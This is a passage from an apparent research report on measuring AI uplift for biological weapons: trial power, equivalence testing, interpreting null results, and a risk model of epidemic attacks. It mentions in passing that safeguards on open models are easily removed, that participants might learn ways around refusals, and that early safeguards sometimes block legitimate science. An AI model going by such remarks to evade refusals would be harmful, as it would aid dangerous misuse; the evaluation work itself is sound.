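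Random assignment would settle this, but no published uplift trial in biology appears to have randomly assigned training in model use. The trials with a course gave it to everyone, so they had no untrained group for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o follow-up did randomly assign safeguard level, among both experts and novices, but OpenAI published too little of the result to answer the question.

### A medical trial with the public

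The gap between models and their users also appears outside biology, in a much larger trial. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, as a control, whatever sources they normally would.

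On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms, and they did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

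Refusals are unlikely to explain this result, since the questions were ordinary requests for medical advice. The result suggests that removing a model's safeguards would not by itself close the gap between what the model can do and what an untrained person gets from it. This conclusion probably applies to biology as well.

The size of the gap carries over less well. Participants had a short conversation with models from 2024 about an illness they did not have. Someone trying to make a weapon could spend months with a newer model, see an experiment fail and go back with better questions. The models working alone also received the whole scenario, whereas participants had to decide which parts to pass on. No one in a laboratory has a complete written description of the problem to give a model.

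People can score well below a model working alone and still gain a lot from using it. Zhang and colleagues' novices fell well short of the models on several tests but did far better than with the internet alone. The Oxford participants also fell short of the models, but they gained nothing. Uplift depends on how people would have done without the model, which the model's solo score does not measure.

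### Why differences in uplift need so many people

Testing whether experts gain more from a model than novices do means testing for an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another. This takes a far larger trial than testing whether the model helps at all.

Suppose *N* people divide equally between a model arm and an internet-only arm, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average gain is

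√(σ² / (*N*/2) + σ² / (*N*/2)) = 2σ / √*N*

To compare the gains of experts and novices, researchers must divide the same people into four groups of *N*/4. Each group's average is less precise, and all four enter the calculation:

√(4 × σ² / (*N*/4)) = 4σ / √*N*

The standard error for an interaction is twice as large as for an average gain. Because standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size.

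OpenAI's trial had 25 people in each of its four groups. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, an assumed figure, each group's average has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4. The gap between the two gains has one of

√(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8 points

The gap was 0.63 points, which is smaller than its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +2.2, so the data are also consistent with students gaining nearly a point more than experts. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed spread. A gap of 0.63 would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.8, which is implausibly low for scores on a ten-point scale.

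OpenAI's trial had 100 people. With a standard deviation of 2, a trial would need about 126 people to have 80% power to detect an average gain of one point. It would need about 500 to detect a one-point difference between two gains, and nearly 1,300 to detect a true difference of 0.63 points.

Active Site's larger trial was also too small to reliably detect whether experience with language models changes how much they help. Judging by the width of its interval, the trial had 80% power only if one standard deviation more experience multiplied the models' effect on the odds of success by at least about 2.8. By comparison, the models multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by only about 1.8.

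Whether novices or experts gain more can also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 40% to 60%, experts would gain more in percentage points (20 against 5), but novices would have the larger risk ratio (2 against 1.5). Researchers who do not choose the scale in advance can report whichever result they prefer.

### A trial that crosses training with access

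The fourfold penalty does not apply to every question about skill and access. If researchers randomly assign people to a safeguarded or a research-only model, both groups would have done equally well on average with the internet alone. That common starting point cancels out:

uplift without safeguards − uplift with safeguards = average score without safeguards − average score with safeguards

Researchers can then measure the effect of safeguards on uplift by comparing two groups. They can do the same for training in model use, as long as the training doesn't help people who have no model. They could check this by training part of the internet-only arm, since a course on asking good questions might improve web searches too. But they can't randomly assign biological expertise. Experts and novices start from different levels, so each group needs its own internet-only arm.

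A crossed design assigns training and access separately, so that every combination occurs. In the invented example of dilution near the start of this report, 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, and such a trial would find these success rates:

| | Safeguarded model | Research-only model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 17% |
| Full training | 26% | 35% |

Training raises success by 12.6 points with safeguards and by 18 without them, an average of 15.3. About 230 people across the four groups would give 80% power to detect that average. Removing the safeguards raises success by 6.3 points on average, and detecting this would take about 1,340 people. The effect of training is 5.4 points larger without safeguards, and detecting this interaction would take about 7,300 people. The sensible aim is therefore to measure the two average effects and report the interaction as a rough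 estimate.

Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, wet-lab trials with these numbers of people would cost nearly $3 million, $17 million and $90 million. Written tasks are much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues paid their coding participants $50 an hour, and at that rate 1,300 people working for five hours would earn about $325,000, though biologists with doctorates would expect more.

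For written tasks about weapons, security is the greater obstacle. OpenAI accepted only American citizens and permanent residents, checked them for criminal records and had them sign confidentiality agreements. It ran its models on isolated servers and tried to keep the number of participants low, because more people learn about biological threats with each new trial. A crossed design needs many more participants, and half of those given a model would get one that answers dangerous questions. Training participants would also be hazardous if it taught them ways around refusals.

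Harmless tasks would avoid most of these problems, but they rarely trigger safeguards, so a safeguarded model and a research-only model would differ little. A developer could get around this by making a model refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as brewing, and then removing those refusals for a random half of the participants. The refusals would have to be about as hard to evade as the real ones, and people might try harder to evade them because the topic is harmless. Researchers could randomly assign participants to training now, without this workaround, using public models and routine laboratory tasks like Active Site's.

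## What a null result can support

A null result supports the conclusion that a model is safe only if the trial would probably have detected an uplift large enough to matter. Even then, the conclusion applies only to models, people and tasks much like those in the trial.

### How large an effect a trial can miss

OpenAI's 2024 trial had 25 people in each arm of each cohort. With arms of that size, a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold has 80% power only if the true gain is at least

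(1.64 + 0.84) × √(2 / 25) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

The 1.64 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the statistical power. At a threshold of 0.5%, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect is nearly 1 standard deviation. A Bonferroni correction for OpenAI's 50 comparisons requires a threshold of 0.1%, which raises the smallest detectable gain to about 1.1 standard deviations.

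Assuming accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10, the trial could reliably detect a gain from GPT-4 only if it was at least about 1.4 points without a correction, or about 2.2 points with one. A true gain of 0.88 points, the amount OpenAI measured among experts, would be statistically significant a little less than half the time without the correction and about one time in twenty with it. A null result was therefore likely even if GPT-4 helped experts that much. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

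Active Site's researchers expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people in each arm. They recruited enough people, but far fewer succeeded than expected. Using the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet-only arm, Hong and colleagues estimated the trial's power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with a model. The trial would therefore have failed to detect a near doubling of the success rate almost two times in three.

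### What the interval excludes

Statistical power is most useful for planning a trial. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

In Active Site's trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the model arm than in the internet-only arm, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6 points. This is evidence against a 10-point rise from model access, at least for able students with supplied materials, eight weeks and mid-2025 models. But the risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval reaching 2.62, so the same data are also consistent with model access more than doubling the success rate.

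These statements are compatible because doubling a low rate adds few percentage points. If the true success rates were 4% without a model and 9% with one, the gain would be 5 percentage points, but the risk ratio would be 2.25. With those true rates, the trial could easily have produced its five successes without a model and four with one by chance.

Hong and colleagues' Bayesian analysis narrows the range somewhat, but the range still includes a doubling of the success rate. For the core sequence, the analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the models helped.

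### What a 10-point rise could mean for risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses the same ten-point threshold to turn trial results into estimates of risk. Righetti, who also worked on Active Site's trial, wrote the study for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers attacks by one person or a very small group who make a virus to start an epidemic.

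The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

Righetti asks what would happen if AI systems met two conditions. First, a trial finds that they enable 10 percentage points more people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. Second, they help such people write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9 from an expert panel like RAND's. No plan in RAND's own study scored that high.

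| | Without the AI systems | With the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates able to make the virus | 1% | 11% |
| Biology PhDs able to make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The 90% ranges in brackets overlap. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, in which the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

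Active Site's result does not show that this scenario is out of reach. Most of its participants were undergraduates, and they had eight weeks of half-days rather than three months. Their tasks were also easier than Righetti's, because they worked with harmless materials and did not have to combine the steps. A model might help less on the harder project because more can go wrong, or more because there are more problems to solve. The GovAI threshold also includes attack planning, which Active Site did not test.

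A trial that excludes a gain of 10 percentage points may still be consistent with a large proportional increase in risk. Righetti's model multiplies its quantities, so the risk from STEM graduates is proportional to the share who can make the virus. If that share starts at 1%, a gain of one percentage point doubles the risk from this group.

### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

No trial can prove that a model has exactly zero effect, but a large enough one can show that any effect is probably too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, equivalence testing. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. They then use one-sided tests on two hypotheses, that the true effect is above the upper margin and that it is below the lower margin. If they reject both at the 5% level,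 they conclude that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly within the margins.

For weapons, only the upper margin matters, because a model that made attackers less capable would not be a concern. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers can run only the test against that margin in such cases. The next table applies this test to the published null results. OpenAI's figures are again based on an assumed standard deviation of 2 points.

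| Comparison | Measured gain | The test excludes gains above about |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, both models | −0.22 points out of 9 | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI, students | 0.25 points out of 10 | 1.2 points |
| OpenAI, experts | 0.88 points out of 10 | 1.8 points |
| Active Site, all core tasks | −1.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Active Site, virus production | 6.3 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
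| Active Site, cell culture | 13.6 percentage points | 26 percentage points |

None of the six comparisons found a significant difference, but some are much less reassuring than others. The cell culture result is compatible with model access helping an additional quarter of participants succeed. RAND's apparently tight bound comes from only twelve plans and applies to models that often refused to answer.

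Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one that their result happens to satisfy. Active Site registered its trial as a test for a gain, not equivalence, so the table's last three rows are an after-the-fact reading of its data.

Choosing a margin is difficult because there is no agreement on how much uplift is dangerous. OpenAI said so in 2024, and Righetti's model is one attempt at an answer. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to consider the consequences of acting on the result and to justify their choice of margin openly. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a bad rule for weapons research, because a developer could declare a larger gain negligible by running a smaller trial.

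Strict margins also require many participants. According to Lakens, showing with 80% power that an effect lies within 0.8 standard deviations of zero takes 28 people in each group, while a margin of 0.2 takes 429. Testing only the upper margin takes a little over a quarter fewer people. Ruling out a doubling of a 6.6% success rate would take between 350 and 400 people in each group, even if the model had no effect. Ruling out a doubling of Righetti's 1% rate would take about 2,600 in each group, or about $64 million at Active Site's cost per participant.

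### Missed effects and false alarms

Conventional statistical settings allow a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. They do not reflect OpenAI's warning that missed effects may be worse than false alarms.

Researchers can change this balance without recruiting more participants by choosing a different significance threshold. If a model adds half a standard deviation and each arm has 25 people, a one-sided test at 0.1% detects the gain about 8% of the time. At 5% it does so a little over half the time, and at 20% about four times in five. But at 20%, one in five useless models would also appear to help. That may be acceptable if a positive result only prompts a larger trial, but such a result would be a poor basis for withdrawing a product.

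Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, a small, noisy trial usually produces a null result, so a developer who is reassured by null results has little reason to run a bigger one. In an equivalence test, the same trial usually fails to show that the effect is negligible, so the developer would have to keep its safeguards or collect more data.

### From a safeguarded model to an unrestricted one

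RAND's null result came from models that refused many requests. It is evidence about whether those products added risk at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether the underlying models could have helped an attacker.

Generalizing from a research-only version of a model to the public version is safer than the reverse. People who gain nothing from a version that never refuses are unlikely to gain more from one that sometimes does. A precise null result with the research-only version would therefore also apply to the public one, unless the two differ in other ways, such as the tools they can use.

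A null result with the safeguards on would offer little reassurance about a model that anyone can download. Marcus points out that people can easily remove the safeguards from open-source models.

### From novices to more capable users

Active Site's result does not directly apply to a biology graduate with a year of laboratory experience. Such a person may need help with only one or two steps, and a model that cannot take a beginner through a whole project might still provide that help.

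Extending the result to novices who use models well is also risky, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating it as a worst-case estimate. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would perform if a company released the model and people became much better at using AI over the next few years. The second question usually matters more for safety, but a trial with ordinary participants answers only the first. To approach the second, researchers would have to train participants for much longer or recruit people already very good at using models.

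### From a few weeks to a year

Giving participants more time can increase the gain from model access or remove it. Suppose 1% of the people still trying succeeded each week with the internet alone, and 1.5% succeeded with a model. After eight weeks, 7.7% of the internet group and 11.4% of the model group would have succeeded, a difference that a trial of Active Site's size would miss about four times in five. After a year, the figures would be 41% and 54%, so the gap would have grown from under 4 percentage points to nearly 14. If everyone continued for several years, the gap would close because almost everyone would have succeeded.

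These numbers assume that nobody gives up and that the weekly chance of success stays the same. In practice, people learn from failure, and some reach a problem they cannot solve. In Active Site's trial, the internet-only arm was slower at cell culture, so a longer trial might have shrunk the gain there. It might also have enlarged the gain in the harder tasks, where participants with models tended to get further without finishing.

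### From an old model to a new one

Null results go out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that held Active Site's participants back. But a precise null result would still show how far the next model had to improve, so Marcus slightly overstated the point when he wrote in 2024 that even if GPT-4 was not good enough to help an expert build something dangerous, we could infer nothing from this about GPT-5.

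How long a null result stays useful depends on why participants failed. The next model may change the outcome if they failed because the model gave them wrong advice, but better text will help less if they failed because their hands were unsteady. This supports the recommendation in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that future studies concentrate on how uplift happens.

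Researchers can also compare an old model with a new one directly. In a pilot outside biology, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

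A biology trial could use the same design to update an earlier result:

uplift of new model = uplift of old model + (average score with new model − average score with old model)

To add a trial's result to that of an earlier one, researchers would have to match the earlier trial's participants and task, and the sum would carry the uncertainty of both trials. They would also have to keep a running total of the changes. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point keeps moving and a series of modest improvements can add up to a large change that goes unnoticed.

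### Whether trials overstate the danger

Most of the gaps between trials and reality described so far suggest that a null result may miss some uplift, but there is also a good case that trials exaggerate what a real attacker would gain. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory, clearly defined goals and a course on language models, and it simplified the cloning task. Someone working alone would have none of these advantages and would have to avoid attracting attention.

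These advantages make success in a trial more likely than success outside it, but their effect on uplift is less clear. For example, if a model raises success in the laboratory from 5% to 10%, and only a fifth of the people who manage the laboratory work could manage everything else, overall success rises from 1% to 2%. The trial overstated the gain, which is 1 percentage point instead of 5, but the model still doubles the chance of success. If the model also helped with the other work, raising that share from 20% to 30%, overall success would triple to 3%, and the trial would have understated the proportional effect.

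Other features of a trial, such as Active Site's bans on posting questions online and studying at home, have the opposite effect. A committed attacker might also work harder than a paid participant, though fear of discovery might make the attacker slower and more careless. METR says in its post on the trial that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The available evidence supports that view, and the answer probably differs between absolute and proportional gains.

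The same uncertainty limits the use of a positive result as a lower bound. Novices in Anthropic's 2025 trial wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4, so people with a stronger model and more practice would probably gain at least as much on the same task. But the result does not set a lower limit on their gain in a laboratory, where a better plan may still fail. Even for the same task, the lower end of the confidence interval is a more cautious lower bound than the measured gain, because small trials that find large effects often overestimate them by chance.

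### How often to repeat the trials

In a post for METR, Righetti draws policy lessons from Active Site's trial, starting with timing. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a careful trial takes many weeks. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, about two a year at first, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests used for each release are still reliable.

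Active Site published its results almost eight months after the trial began. If a new trial began every six months and its results took as long to publish, the latest published result would describe models that had been available for about eight to 14 months. According to the post, future trials should take less time to set up. The post also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

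The proposal works only if companies can reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

According to the post, a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, is a bigger obstacle to trials than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun such benchmarks on each new model, but the post says models now beat most of them within months. It also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true of the practical work, but dividing the same people among more models leaves fewer in each arm and makes a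 null result even less informative.

METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because the filters take months to develop and they improve with use. A company that waits for a clear positive result may have to delay a release or rely on untested protections. But early safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions.

### The case for studying experts

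METR's post recommends starting pilot trials with experts now. Some people go further and argue that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift. In their view, experts benefit from a new model first, and by the time a beginner can complete a difficult project with AI, people with partial training may have been using the same abilities for years. Rules triggered only by novice uplift would therefore take effect too late.

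Some past efforts to make or use biological weapons appear to have involved people with scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the United States would have about 300 such people, but its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. Righetti's more detailed model assumes that, before AI adds to the risk, biology PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack, but that there are more than 100 times as many STEM graduates. By its central estimates, STEM graduates account for roughly 70% of the increase in risk and biology PhDs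 for at most a tenth.

However, that split depends on assuming that AI makes STEM graduates eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and PhDs only twice as likely. Trials would have to establish whether that is true. The model also leaves out much of the risk from experts, such as the possibility that AI helps the most skilled people create something worse than any known virus.

Even if novices account for most of the eventual risk, trials with experts could give an earlier warning. This depends on the task, since a model might help beginners first on work that experts already do well. People in between, such as biology graduates who know the basic techniques but have never worked with viruses, may be the most informative group.

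Experts are harder to study because they differ widely from one another. Random assignment would still make the arms similar on average, but a trial would need many people to overcome the variation. A crossover trial reduces this problem by having each person do one task with a model and a matched task without it, with half the participants using the model first. If participants' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs a fifth as many people as a trial with separate arms. However, participants may carry what they learn from the model into the task they do without it. Researchers would also have to find two tasks of equal difficulty and, for work on new weapons, decide how to score an answer that nobody can safely test.
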